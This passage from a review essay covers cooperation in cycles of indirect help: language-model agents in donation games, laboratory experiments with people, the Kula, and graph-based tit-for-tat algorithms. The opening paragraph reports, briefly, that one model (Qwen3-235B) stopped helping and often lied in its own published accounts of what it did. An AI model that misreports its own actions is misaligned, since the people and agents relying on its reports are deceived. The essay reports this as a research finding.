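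Agents also need to agree on what public information means. When recipients could publish only a 0 or a 1, o4-mini helped in 20% of cases if the agents weren't told what these meant, and in 99% if they knew that 1 meant approval. Letting donors publish their own accounts of what they did did little to reduce cooperation among the strongest models, but Qwen3-235B stopped helping and often lied about it.

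Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that honest gossip can sustain cooperation if δ is at least c/b. But the strategy in their proof has the same weakness as image scoring. A donor who refuses to help a known defector is also reported as defecting, so the donor would do better to help. The result holds if the agents interpret reports by the standing rule, which excuses such refusals.

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) study how far reputational information has to spread. Their agents learn by trial and error instead of using language models, and a single setting determines whether they keep their opinions private or share them with nearby agents or with everyone. How widely the agents shared their opinions affected cooperation in both a prisoner's dilemma with randomly drawn groups and a game about harvesting a shared resource. But each agent's reward depends directly on its reputation,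 so the agents have a reason to protect their reputations even if nobody withholds help from a defector.

In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a public goods game for random groups of three to study whether language models would excuse a justified refusal. They first searched for combinations of a rule for judging others and a rule for acting that could resist defectors. When the pot multiplied contributions by 2, 656 combinations sustained cooperation. At a multiplier of 1.1, only 128 remained, all following the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". In a ring, help goes to one agent rather than a common pot, so the same principle reduces to helping a good successor and refusing a bad one.

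Of the 128 combinations, 12 had a tipping point. If too few players had good reputations at the start, the population slid into general defection, because players with bad reputations could hardly ever regain good ones. The standing rule for the ring avoids this problem because an agent can restore its standing with a single act of help.

Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players' actions in this game, with 50 runs for each situation. When given only the basic facts, both models approved of nearly all contributions and disapproved of nearly all refusals, much as in image scoring. When given more background on how norms sustain cooperation, they excused refusals more often if both other players were bad, but only a minority of refusals if exactly one was. If such models judged refusals in a ring the same way, they would condemn C for punishing A, and B would then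 refuse C.

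## How people behave in cycles of help

In *Indirect Reciprocity in Cyclical Networks*, Greiner and Levati (2003) put people in rings of three or six, where each person could pass money to the next. They tripled whatever a player passed on, which gave the same ratio of benefit to cost as the running example. Some players kept the same partners, while others joined a new group for each repetition. Everyone first decided simultaneously, and later one after another. As Stanca (2007) explains in *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity*, players knew only what they had received, so they could practise upstream reciprocity but could not judge their successors.

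Indirect return was enough to make mutual cooperation possible, but strategic considerations and group size also affected cooperation. We would expect both effects in theory, because upstream tit-for-tat requires more patience in a longer ring, and a player who changes groups every round can hardly count on getting help back.

However, changing the groups did not fully rule out self-interest. Stanca points out that the same people could meet more than once over 40 repetitions in groups of three, and that the experimenters drew the groups from smaller pools than the participants knew. A player who suspected this had some reason to keep passing help on.

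Yamagishi and Cook (1993) compared a ring with a common pot, using groups of four. According to *Swift Neighbors and Persistent Strangers* (Buchan, Croson and Dawes, 2002), one person's contribution to a pot makes only a small difference to each of the others, so nobody feels very responsible for what any one of them receives, while in a ring each recipient depends entirely on one giver. Yamagishi and Cook concluded that some networks may make cooperation more likely than other groups of the same size do. But the two arrangements also differ in whom a refusal hurts, so more help in the ring would not by itself show that a sense of responsibility caused it.

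### Repaying the helper or passing help on

Do people repay a helper more readily than they pass the help on to someone else? Two experiments give different answers.

Buchan and colleagues recruited 548 students in Beijing, Seoul, Osaka and Madison, Wisconsin. Each student received 10 dollars or an equivalent sum and played once. Senders could give any part of their money to a responder, and the experimenters tripled the gift. Responders could then give away any part of the money they now held, but the experimenters did not triple this second gift.

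In the direct version, the second gift went back to the sender. In the group version, four people formed a ring in which A sent money to B, B gave to C, C sent to D, and D gave to A. Its instructions mentioned "three other people", and each group's sheets had their own colour. The strangers version had the same incentives, but the experimenters chose partners at random and did nothing to suggest a group. Nobody, including the staff, could connect a choice with a person.

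| | Direct | Group | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent, out of 1,000 | 635 | 480 | 387 |
| Share of their money that responders gave | 35% | 18% | 14% |
| Sender's approximate net gain | 380 | −40 | −85 |

The last row is a rough calculation from the averages in the other two. Senders gained a lot when responders could repay them directly, and lost a little otherwise. In the ring, A's gift could not affect what A received, because D responded to C, and C decided at the same time as A. A purely selfish A would therefore have sent nothing, but senders in the two indirect versions gave away between 39% and 48% of their money.

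Participants sent significantly less and returned significantly smaller shares in the indirect versions than in the direct one. Levels differed between countries, but the effect of the game's version did not differ significantly between them. With the group label alone, the amount sent rose from 387 to 480. The label seems to have worked mainly on participants whom a questionnaire classed as individualists, who saw members of their coloured group as more similar to themselves than strangers were. Those classed as collectivists saw no difference, perhaps because a group that exists for an hour means little to them.

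Stanca also used a ring of four, but tripled every gift. Everyone started with 20 tokens. A1 sent tokens to B1 and A2 sent tokens to B2, then B1 and B2 responded. In one treatment, each B could repay the A who had helped them. In another, B1 knew what A1 had sent and could give to A2, which is upstream reciprocity. In the third, B1 could again give to A2 but knew what A2 had sent to B2, which is downstream reciprocity.

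The second movers decided twice. They first stated how much they would give in response to each of the 21 amounts the first mover could have sent. They then learned the actual amount and decided again. A coin toss determined which decision counted for payment.

| | Direct | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| First movers sent | 7.6 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Second movers gave: plans | 6.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
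| Second movers gave: actual decisions | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Correlation with amount sent: plans | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with amount sent: actual decisions | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Stanca's main result, that people pass help on more strongly than they repay it, holds for second movers' plans but not for their actual decisions. In their actual decisions, they gave most in the direct treatment, though the differences between treatments were not statistically significant. This may be partly because planned responses in the direct and upstream treatments were almost the same for gifts of up to about five tokens and diverged only for larger ones. Actual gifts in the upstream treatment averaged 6.3 tokens, so many second movers received gifts too small for the difference to show.

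The sample was also small. Each of the three treatments had two sessions of 24 students, which makes 144 participants (the total given in the paper is 96), half of them second movers. The firmer result is that second movers in all three treatments gave more when the first mover had sent more, although none of them could gain by doing so.

Stanca suggests that a gift seems kinder when the giver could not have hoped for repayment, as in this ring. A direct gift might be an investment. Herne, Lappalainen and Kestilä-Kekkonen (2013), in *Experimental comparison of direct, general, and indirect reciprocity*, also found all three kinds of reciprocity in an experiment where giving brought no gain in efficiency.

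Two older experiments that Stanca reviews don't settle whether people respond more strongly by repaying help or by passing it on. Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001) swapped partners between two sender-responder pairs and found that the average return on money sent was positive only when responders gave to the other sender, though the difference was not statistically significant. Güth and colleagues (2001) used a similar arrangement and found that senders invested much less when they could not expect direct repayment. Their responders knew both what they had received and what their own recipient had sent to somebody else, so they had both upstream and downstream motives for giving.

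Indirect return seems to reduce what people are willing to send in the first place, at least in Buchan's large sample and in Güth's experiment. It is less clear whether it also weakens their response to help. The studies may disagree partly because each token that Stanca's responders gave brought the recipient three, while the money that Buchan's responders gave was not multiplied. Experience of a particular partner may also matter more in repeated games. Horita (2020) reports that earlier mutual cooperation and defection had greater effects on later cooperation in direct games than in generalised ones.

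### What players can see

In theory, downstream reciprocity works better than upstream reciprocity in long rings because punishment comes sooner. But Stanca's participants planned to respond more to what they had received than to what their successor had done for somebody else, which suggests that being helped influences people more than seeing others help.

Public information also affects the person others are watching. Engelmann and Fischbacher, whose experiment Stanca reviews, gave only half of the players a public record of their past help at any one time. Players with a record helped more than twice as often as those without one. Some players without a record still helped, although they had no strategic reason to, and they took the recipient's record into account.

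Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels varied how much players knew about each other's past decisions. Over 14 rounds, no two people met more than once. Helping rose when donors knew whether the recipient had helped at the last opportunity, and rose further when they also knew whether the recipient's own partner had helped before that. People need this second piece of information to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one, so the result gives some support to rules based on standing.

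These experiments matched people in random pairs, so their results, like those for language-model agents, may not carry over to a ring. Seinen and Schram's experiment ran for 90 rounds in groups of 14, so the same people met repeatedly, and some of the apparent indirect reciprocity may have been direct repayment. Participants were told that their groups were twice their actual size, and how much this mattered depends on how often they expected to meet the same person again.

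### Gifts around the islands and marriages around a circle

The best-known cycle of giving outside the laboratory is the Kula, a system of ceremonial exchange among islands off eastern New Guinea, including the Trobriands. Bronisław Malinowski described it in *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922). Necklaces of red shell travel clockwise around the islands, and armbands of white shell travel anticlockwise. Participants keep a valuable for a while before passing it on, and their partnerships can last a lifetime.

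Objects move in a circle in the Kula, but the exchange is not a circular dilemma because each pair of partners can reciprocate directly. Necklaces travel one way around the ring and armbands travel the other. If A gives B a necklace, B later gives A an armband, and if B fails to do so, A can withhold the next necklace. If only necklaces circulated, A would receive them only from the partner on the other side and could do nothing if B kept everything.

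The Kula also differs from the experiments in that partners know each other and do not bargain over the return gift, which may strengthen their relationship. *Risk and trust in social exchange* reports an experiment on direct exchange in which people developed more trust and commitment when they gave without agreed terms than when they negotiated. The explanation is that a partner can prove trustworthy only if there was a risk of disappointment. Molm, Collett and Schaefer (2007) extended the argument to one-way chains of giving and found even stronger solidarity there than in either form of direct exchange. The lack of bargaining may thus help members of a ring trust each other once it is running, even if it makes the ring harder to start.

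Marriage between groups can come closer to a true ring. In *The Elementary Structures of Kinship* (1949), the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss distinguished "restricted exchange", in which two groups marry into each other, from "generalised exchange", in which women from group A marry men from B, women from B marry men from C, and women from C marry men from A. In this account, A has no claim on B for a wife in return and depends on C instead. Later anthropologists criticised the description of marriage as groups giving and receiving wives.

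A simple rule can keep such a circle going once it has formed, if all the groups follow it. If children belong to their father's group and each man marries a daughter of his mother's brother, he marries into the group his mother came from. Men of B then marry women of A in every generation, and each group needs to know only where its own wives come from.

In 1997 the sociologist Peter Bearman reported finding a cycle of exchange in marriage records from Groote Eylandt, an island off northern Australia. In his description of such systems, quoted by Buchan and colleagues, value must pass through everyone in the cycle before a giver receives anything in return. Bearman held that direct and generalised exchange both depend on a norm of reciprocity. Marriage records can show that families followed a circular pattern, but they are weaker evidence of why. Families who feared their elders' disapproval,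 or who did what their parents had done, could have left the same records as families who felt obliged to repay a gift.

### Strategy, gratitude, norms or confusion

People may help their successor because they expect to gain from it, feel grateful for being helped, think it is the right thing to do, or misunderstand their situation. They may also be generous regardless of how they were treated, so experimenters have to measure that generosity before they can attribute any help to reciprocity.

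In *Pay It Forward*, Chuan and Zhang (2025) isolate the effect of receiving help with an open chain of three people. The first person can give a chip worth a dollar to the second, and the second can give one to the third. Each chip a player gives becomes two. In a control game, the first person makes no decision and the second starts with three chips, the number they would have had after a gift. The second person therefore faces the same distribution of money whether or not they have received help, so any difference in giving must come from the help.

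| Situation of the second person | Share who gave |
|---|---|
| First person had no choice | 44.7% |
| First person gave, and the second could not otherwise have given | 53.1% |
| First person gave, though the second could have given anyway | 54.1% |
| First person refused | 23.3% |

Receiving help raised giving by eight or nine percentage points. The effect is statistically clear, but about five-sixths of the giving by people who had received help would apparently have happened anyway. The drop after a refusal, to 23.3%, was larger, but this may be partly because the second person had only one chip and would have been left with nothing after giving it away.

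Suppose people in a ring of three reacted as strongly as the last two rows suggest. A's help would make B 31 percentage points more likely to help C, which would make C about 9.5 points more likely to help A. With a benefit of 3, A could expect less than 0.3 back for a cost of 1, so a selfish agent would not start a cycle. But a single refusal would soon lose its effect, whereas under strict tit-for-tat it would go round forever. If such people kept passing help on, they would settle at helping about a third of the time, because some people would give even after receiving nothing.

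The prospect of starting a chain of gifts did not make people more generous. About 40% of people in the first position gave when they knew that the second person could pass the gift on, compared with 44.7% in the control game, where the recipient could not. Chuan and Zhang attribute this partly to a dislike of unequal outcomes. They mention a chain of 900 cars at a Dairy Queen in Minnesota, where customers paid for the order behind them, but their results suggest that such chains are easier to continue than to start.

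Two experiments suggest that the hope of repayment explains less than half of what people send in a single round. In Buchan's experiment, senders gave 39% less to strangers than when they could expect direct repayment. In Stanca's, first movers gave 17% less when their giving could not lead to any return, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hope of repayment probably explains more in a long-lasting ring, where a refusal has consequences.

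Gratitude is harder to separate from norms. Chuan and Zhang fitted a model with three motives, altruism, reciprocity and dislike of inequality, to each participant's choices. The full model explained the behaviour of 90% of participants. It explained 70% without reciprocity, 30% without altruism and 88% without dislike of inequality. Reciprocity in this model means a wish to be kind after somebody has been kind, which could come from gratitude or from a belief that people ought to pass kindness on.

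In *The Broken Chain*, Schnedler (2022) tries to separate two reasons why people who have experienced stinginess may be stingy themselves. They may be upset, or they may have learned that others consider stinginess acceptable. Schnedler gave participants either a fun or an annoying job, then let them decide whether to be generous to a stranger. They could not copy the treatment they had received, so a change in generosity would have pointed to emotion. Schnedler presents the outcome as evidence against the emotional explanation. However, an annoying job may not provoke the same feelings as a refusal by another person, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the influence of mood in general than against that of gratitude for a costly gift.

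The evidence for norms has a similar gap. Responders in Buchan's experiment gave 35% of their money to the person who had helped them and 14% to 18% to others. If they had followed a general norm that anyone who receives must give, they should have given the same share whoever got it. A narrower norm of repaying one's own benefactor and a wish to reward that person both fit these figures well. Buchan and colleagues add a third possibility, that responders in the indirect versions felt free to give little because the recipient could not tell whether they were mean or had received little themselves.

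Confusion may explain some of the help that remains. In *The Social Exchange Heuristic*, Yamagishi, Terai and colleagues propose that people tend to treat any exchange as part of a continuing relationship, because wrongly assuming that nobody will find out can harm them in ordinary life. Their first experiment had 78 participants play a prisoner's dilemma, and those who had time beforehand to think about the game and their partner's choice cooperated less. Buchan and Stanca both made participants answer questions about the rules before playing. Such questions identify people who misunderstand the payments, but not those who understand them and still act from a habit that suits longer relationships. This habit could also make people respond to the size of a gift, so the correlations in Stanca's experiment do not rule it out.

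Short games between anonymous players are useful because they remove strategic reasons to help, but they also remove much of what might make gratitude or norms effective, such as knowing who gave the gift and having to face that person later. Neighbours or trading partners might therefore still sustain a cycle even if players in these games give little. High giving in a short game also does not show that a ring would last after its members had seen a few refusals.

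In repeated rings, several motives can explain the same behaviour. If B stops helping C after A has failed to help B, B may be punishing, resentful, following a norm or expecting less help in future. Changing the length of the ring helps to separate these motives. Gratitude depends on what B has received, so it should be about as strong in a ring of six as in a ring of three, whereas the strategic value of helping falls when help must pass through more people to return. Greiner and Levati found that group size mattered, which suggests that some of their players were acting strategically, although a longer ring also contains more people who might break the cycle before anyone's gratitude can have an effect.

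## Algorithms that search for cycles of help

In the experiments with people, experimenters arranged the ring and told each participant whom they could help. In other settings, agents may first have to find a cycle and, if there are several, settle on one. Software agents can do this by treating all possible help as a network and searching it for routes that lead back to themselves. Le Gléau and colleagues built an algorithm of this kind, graph-based tit-for-tat, and tested it in a game with known payoffs. In a companion paper, they combined it with learned behaviour in the coin game described at the start.

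### A prisoner's dilemma on a graph

The game is a "graph-based iterated prisoner's dilemma". A weighted arrow from one agent to another sets the maximum help the first can give the second, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Each agent may also have a limit on its total effort. In every round, each agent chooses how much to help each of the others. If its choices add up to more than its limit, the game scales them all down in proportion. The agents know the graph and the limits, and they see what every agent did in the previous round. They don't know which round will be the last, so they cannot reason backwards from it.

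Each pair of agents plays a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5 that Axelrod made standard. Both get 3 if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 5. For partial help, the game takes a weighted average of the four payoffs. If agent i helps agent j to degree x, and j helps i to degree y, then i gets

3xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y = 1 − x + 4y − xy.

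In a ring of three, help between any two agents can go only one way, so one of the two degrees is always 0. A gets 1 − x from its game with B, whom it helps to degree x, and 1 + 4y from its game with C, who helps it to degree y. The total is 2 − x + 4y. Helping fully therefore lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 4. If everyone helps fully, each agent gets 5, and if nobody helps, each gets 2.

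The last term in the formula, −xy, matters only when two agents help each other. It lowers each agent's gain from full mutual help to 2, while each member of a ring gains 3, so this game favours rings over pairs. In the running example, where the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, members of pairs and rings both gain 2.

### Finding a route back to oneself

The algorithm uses a flow network, a standard tool from computer science. A flow network is like a system of pipes between a source and a sink. Each pipe has a capacity, and each junction passes on exactly what it receives. The maximum flow is the most that can run from source to sink. Here the junctions are agents, the pipes are their opportunities to help, and the flow is help.

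In each round, an agent (say A) goes through five steps:

1. A looks at how much each of the others gave in the previous round. If B gave little, A lowers the weight of its own link to B.
2. A looks at how much help it received itself. If it received little, it lowers the total effort it is willing to make.
3. A turns the graph into a flow network that starts and ends with itself. A source feeds into A, with a capacity equal to the effort from step 2. Every arrow that used to point at A now leads to a sink instead.
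4. A computes the maximum flow from source to sink. Any flow that reaches the sink has travelled along a route that would bring help back to A.
5. A helps each agent by the amount that the flow assigns to A's link with that agent.

If no route leads back to A, the maximum flow is 0 and A helps nobody. The first member of an open chain therefore gives no help, however much the others would gain.

In an example by Le Gléau and colleagues, four agents, A to D, are arranged in a ring. Each can give up to 1 to the next agent and up to 0.5 to the one after that, but no more than 1 in total. Suppose B has given only 0.6, so A has cut its link to B to 0.6. The maximum flow from A back to A is still 1, because 0.6 can go through B, C and D, and the other 0.4 can go straight to C and then through D. A therefore gives 0.6 to B and 0.4 to C. B loses some help, but A expects to lose nothing by withholding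 it, because the search has found another route back to A.

In a simple ring, A has no such alternative, and the lower of the two limits from steps 1 and 2 sets how much A helps B. The first limit depends on what B did for C, as in downstream reciprocity, and the second on what C did for A, as in upstream reciprocity. Although the algorithm requires both conditions, a single mistake does not end all help, because agents react gradually and give slightly more than they receive.

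Each junction in the flow network passes on exactly what it receives, so the search treats a unit of A's effort as equivalent to a unit of B's. This causes no problem in this game, and it is reasonable when all acts have the same cost and benefit. In the ring with benefit-cost ratios of 3, 0.8 and 2, however, equal efforts leave C worse off, so the algorithm would find the cycle but set the wrong amounts. Finding the right amounts would require a network in which the flow grows or shrinks along each link.

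### Giving slightly more than one receives

Steps 1 and 2 both rely on a version of tit-for-tat for partial help. If a is the agent's own help and b is the help it observes, the rule is

a(t) = αa(t−1) + (1 − α)[r + (1 − r)b(t−1)].

The inertia α is the weight the agent gives to its own previous behaviour. The term in square brackets is the agent's target, which is what the other agent did plus a fraction r of the gap between that and full help. "Generosity" describes r better than "incentive", the term Le Gléau and colleagues use. If α and r are both 0, the agent copies what it observed.

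In the simulations, agents start by giving nothing, so without generosity they would never begin. Suppose every member of a ring applies the rule to its predecessor's help, with the same settings and the same starting level c₀. All of them then help to the same degree c_t in round t, and

c_t = 1 − Q^t(1 − c₀), where Q = α + (1 − α)(1 − r).

The shortfall from full help shrinks by the factor Q in every round. With an inertia of 0.6 and a generosity of 0.7, Q is 0.72. Agents that start at 0 help to degree 0.28 after one round, 0.81 after five and 0.96 after ten. With a generosity of 0.3, Q is 0.88, and the agents help only to degree 0.72 after ten rounds. The length of the ring makes no difference, because all agents increase their help by the same amount in each round.

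As long as r is constant, the same factor also determines how quickly the group recovers from mistakes. If one agent fails to help once, the group falls short by 1 act of help in that round, then 0.72, then 0.52 and so on, for a total of about 3.6. Under strict upstream tit-for-tat, the ring loses one act of help every round forever.

However, constant generosity is easy to exploit. If A never helps, B still ends up helping C to degree r, and C ends up helping A to degree r + (1 − r)r, which is 0.91 when r is 0.7. A then receives help worth 3.64 per round, but would net only 3 by helping. As with forgiving upstream tit-for-tat, a patient agent in a ring of N does worse by defecting only if (1 − r)^(N−1) exceeds c/b. In a ring of three with c/b at 1/4, this means r must be below 0.5.

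Le Gléau and colleagues therefore let generosity adapt. After each round it changes by β(b − a), but it never falls below 0. An agent that gives more than it gets becomes less generous, and one that gets more than it gives becomes more so. They prove that an agent facing a permanent defector loses all its generosity within a finite number of rounds, after which its help dies away, if

β ≥ r₀(1 − α)/a₀,

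where r₀ is its initial generosity and a₀ the help it gives at the start. The condition is awkward to apply, because the simulated agents start with a₀ = 0 and no finite β can then satisfy it.

If the other agent gives nothing, the agent's help falls towards 0 for any positive β. Generosity can only fall in this case. If it settled above 0, the agent's help would settle at the same level, and generosity would then have to keep falling, a contradiction. The condition matters only for whether generosity reaches exactly 0 in a finite time.

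With α and β both at 0.6 and an initial generosity of 0.7, an agent's help to a permanent defector rises to 0.48 in the third round and then declines. In total, it gives away about 2.2 full acts of help. With constant generosity, it would give away 0.7 of an act every round indefinitely.

Adaptation introduces another danger, because if everyone's generosity falls to 0 after a bad spell, nobody has a reason to start again. A third version of the rule restores some generosity at random moments. In the simulations, adaptive agents were safer against defectors and gave others a stronger incentive to help, even with a very small β. The random boosts made the outcome slightly more efficient. The two proofs cover only the response rule, in a simple ring and against a single defector, so the evidence for the complete algorithm comes from simulations.

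### Choosing between cycles

To see what happens when one defector breaks the cycle around a ring, Le Gléau and colleagues gave each agent a second link, to the agent two places ahead. In a ring of six, the other five can then form a cycle without the defector if its predecessor helps its successor directly. If two neighbours defect, the remaining four cannot form a cycle, because no link skips two agents.

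Ordinary tit-for-tat failed completely with six agents and found only cooperation between pairs with four. With three agents, the extra links let every agent help both of the others, so ordinary tit-for-tat does almost as well as possible. If each agent splits the effort of one full act equally between the other two, each gains 2.5 over mutual defection, compared with 3 in a one-way ring.

Graph-based tit-for-tat outperformed the ordinary version in most of these situations, but its success depended on how it searched for cycles. Le Gléau and colleagues compared two ways of finding a maximum flow. The Ford–Fulkerson method (1956) fills the shortest routes first. With four agents, the shortest route from A back to A goes through C, the agent opposite, so the search favours pairs, in which each agent gains 2, over a ring in which each gains 3. The other method assigns a cost to each link and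 finds the maximum flow with the lowest total cost, using costs that favour longer cycles. It was safer against defectors and gave others a stronger incentive to help.

Longer cycles are not always more valuable. With six agents, the shortest routes form two rings of three (A, C and E in one, B, D and F in the other), and everyone gains as much as in a single ring of six. Because the agents in this game see everything, a long ring does not delay punishment, as it does when agents watch only their neighbours. But each additional member is another agent whose mistake or defection can interrupt the cycle.

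The algorithm performed worst when several cycles were equally good. Both search methods were poor at coordinating three or five agents, because with an odd number of agents, two rings include everyone. In one ring, each agent helps the next, and in the other, each helps the next but one. With five agents, the second ring runs from A to C, E, B, D and back to A. With an even number, helping the next but one splits the group into smaller cycles, so only one ring includes everyone.

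Each agent runs its own search, so they may not all pick the same ring. Suppose three agents can each help one other agent once. A and B choose the ring in which A helps B, B helps C and C helps A, but C chooses the opposite direction and helps B. Compared with nobody helping, A loses 1, B gains 6 and C gains 2. The total gain is 7, but it could have been 9. A has received nothing, so it reduces its effort in the next round, although nobody meant to cheat it. If all three chose a direction at random, they would agree a quarter of the time.

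Le Gléau and colleagues leave this problem to future work. The agents start with the same information, so a shared convention would probably solve the simplest cases. For example, if the agents are numbered, they could all prefer the ring in which agent 1 helps the agent with the lowest number. But later each agent has its own adjusted weights, and the best cycle in A's graph may not be the best in C's. A convention also doesn't remove conflicts of interest. If the two directions benefit different members more, each member has a reason to hold out for the one it prefers, and the agents still have to bargain.

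### Learned policies in the coin game

In the graph game, an agent helps by choosing a number. In most realistic settings, it must act over many steps, and nobody tells it which actions count as help. Le Gléau and colleagues dealt with this by training policies in advance. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every situation, and here a small neural network estimates the value of each possible move. Each agent trains one policy for every set of agents it might cooperate with, using the sum of its own reward and theirs as the training reward. The agents train by self-play, which means they play against copies of their own policies.

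During the actual game, graph-based tit-for-tat sets how much the agent cooperates with each of the others. If it sets the degree of cooperation with B to 0.7, the agent chooses at random every five steps whether to cooperate with B, with a 0.7 probability of cooperating. It then follows the corresponding policy until the next choice.

The test was the four-room game, which gives an agent a reward of 2 for a coin of its own colour and a penalty of 1 for collecting another agent's. In the circular layout, A's room contains only B's coins, B's room only C's, C's room only D's, and D's room only A's. No agent can collect its own coins, so a selfish agent does best by collecting nothing.

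Three measures describe each strategy, all multiplied by 100:

- Welfare is the total reward of all four agents per step when everyone uses the strategy.
- The incentive score is what a single agent gains per step by always helping instead of always defecting, when the other three use the strategy.
- The safety score is what an agent gains or loses per step by using the strategy instead of defecting, when the other three always defect.

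| Strategy in the circular game | Welfare | Incentive | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.1 | −15.5 | −1.0 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 5.8 | −18.0 | −1.2 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 65.3 | 18.8 | −0.4 |
| Unconditional help | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 |

Each coin collected in this layout adds 1 to the group's total, because its owner gains 2 and its collector loses 1. Unconditional helpers therefore collect about 68 coins per 100 steps, or 17 each. Each agent in such a group gains about 34 from the coins its predecessor collects for it and loses about 17 by collecting for its successor. A lone helper among defectors has only the loss of about 17, which is close to the safety score of −15.2.

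Graph-based tit-for-tat achieved almost the same welfare as unconditional help and lost almost nothing to defectors. Its incentive score of 18.8 is about as high as possible. An agent's total gain from full cooperation is about 17 per 100 steps, so an agent that always defected must have lost nearly all of it. Ordinary tit-for-tat lost equally little to defectors, but only because it hardly helped anyone.

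The incentive score compares two fixed ways of behaving. It shows that a selfish agent would be better off helping, but no selfish agent in the experiment had the chance to learn this during play. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to notice that helping one agent affects what it gets from another several steps later.

### Recognising help

Agents that follow any form of tit-for-tat need to know who is helping whom. Le Gléau and colleagues compared versions of their algorithm in which the experimenters supplied this information with one in which the agents had to work it out from each other's moves.

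| Version in the circular game | Welfare | Incentive | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant generosity | 64.5 | 2.9 | −6.9 |
| Adaptive generosity | 61.3 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| Adaptive, with random boosts | 64.9 | 14.5 | 0.3 |
| Adaptive, with random boosts, detecting help itself | 57.9 | −16.0 | −14.1 |

The first three rows fit the theory. Agents with constant generosity keep giving something to defectors, so they lose more and deter defection less effectively. Adaptive generosity largely solved this problem but caused a small loss of welfare, and random boosts made up for that loss.

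In the last row, welfare falls only modestly, to 57.9, but the incentive score falls to −16.0 and the safety score to −14.1, almost the same as for unconditional help. These agents had stopped distinguishing helpers from defectors. They did well together because they all helped, but a single defector could have exploited them freely. The good results in the first table presumably also depended on supplied information, since they closely match the rows in which the agents had it.

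The failure probably comes from the detection method. To judge whether B is helping C, an observer estimates the future reward of B and C together if B makes its latest move and then cooperates, and B's own future reward if B makes that move and then acts selfishly. The observer compares the difference between these estimates with the largest difference B could have achieved. But a single wasted move hardly changes the first estimate, because it assumes that B cooperates afterwards. If B stands still instead of fetching C's coin, the estimate falls by only a few percent, and B still appears to be cooperating almost fully. A defector that wastes every move is judged this favourably each time.

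The problem also occurs outside rings. When the four agents formed two pairs that could help each other directly, agents that had to detect help also scored badly, with −7.7 for incentive and −13.2 for safety. A better method might count results over a longer period, such as how many of C's coins B has collected in the last 50 steps.

The agents were better at detecting who could help whom. They estimated this from how much the combined reward of two agents would rise if one of them cooperated. Le Gléau and colleagues also tried a game that switched from pairs to a ring halfway through. Agents that had to work out the structure did much worse than agents that knew it, but better than they would have done under mutual defection.

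The experiments were small. The first table averages five runs of 500 steps and the second only three, which is too few to rank some versions of the graph algorithm. All agents saw the whole game and every move, which firms or countries rarely do. The group's earlier paper, *Game Theory Approach in Multi-agent Resources Sharing*, was more realistic in this respect. It modelled electricity or telecommunications providers that share their surpluses but know only their own state, so they have to tell each other what they need before allocating anything.

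The amount of training required also limits the approach. An agent needs a separate policy for every set of agents it might cooperate with, and the number of sets doubles with each additional agent. Four agents have 16 sets, and twenty have more than a million. Le Gléau and colleagues suggest instead training a single policy per agent that receives the desired degrees of cooperation as part of its input. In their own experiments, they reduced the training needed by using identical rooms, so that all four agents could share one cooperative policy.

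### Newer learning methods

More recent work on reciprocity between learning agents has mostly studied other structures, and several of its methods depend on features that a one-way ring lacks.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) introduces agents called Reciprocators. Each one keeps a running balance of how much every other agent's actions have raised or lowered its own expected reward, and receives an extra internal reward for responding in kind. The method works while all the agents are still learning, and it resists exploitation by more complicated methods. In a ring, however, A would build up a balance with C, which it cannot reward or punish. Its balance with B, the only agent it can affect, would stay at 0.

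*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) is limited to two players for a related reason. With only one opponent, an agent knows who has defected and can punish that opponent. The paper's agent learns a cooperative policy and a hostile one and switches between them. One such agent can induce cooperation in ordinary learners that would otherwise defect. The paper leaves larger groups to future work.

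Part of their method would also need to change for a ring. The agent never sees the other player's rewards, so it estimates them by taking its own estimates of how good each situation is and swapping the two players' actions. This works if both players face the same kind of game, but in the ring, A's reward doesn't depend on what B does. If A swapped their actions, it would wrongly conclude that B gains nothing from A's help, and so it would have no reason to cooperate.

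*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) proposes the method that comes closest to the problem of the ring. An agent's action may affect its own later reward only through a chain of other agents' reactions, which ordinary learning methods treat as noise. The agent in this method instead models how each of the others reacts to reputations, then uses calculus to work out how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its later reward through these reactions.

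In the main test, the learner played with two agents whose behaviour was fixed. One helped more when it and its partner had good reputations, and the other never helped. The learner had to discover whom to help and how to rate the others' behaviour. It averaged 99% of the reference payoff over 20 runs, while three standard methods, which behaved the same way towards everyone, reached between 69% and 80%.

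Lin and colleagues also tested the learner without repeated meetings, so that only reputation could bring help back. Each agent had exactly one opportunity per episode to help each of the others. The learner's payoff fell from 98% to 80% of the reference. In six of seven runs it still learned whom to help, but in all seven it gave everyone the same rating, whatever they had done, because its ratings now affected its own reward too weakly for it to learn from the effect.

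Even in this condition, A and B could help each other, so it was not a circular dilemma. But it suggests that a circular dilemma would be difficult because a learner would have to pick out the small effect of its own help from everything else that changes its reward. In a ring where agents watch only their predecessors, the effect of A's help on what A later receives is the product of all the reactions in between. If each agent passes on 70% of any change, about half of it returns to A in a ring of three, but only 4% in a ring of ten. Because the opponents were fixed, the experiment also does not show whether a group made up entirely of such learners, none of which helps at first, would ever start a cycle.

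Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, studied groups in which every agent learns. They placed 32 agents on networks and had neighbours play ordinary prisoner's dilemmas. Agents cooperated more when they had fewer neighbours and when the average path between two agents was longer. This result probably doesn't carry over to a large ring of one-way help, although such a ring has both features. All the links in the study's networks ran both ways, so an agent with few neighbours could expect to meet the same one again and be repaid or punished by it.

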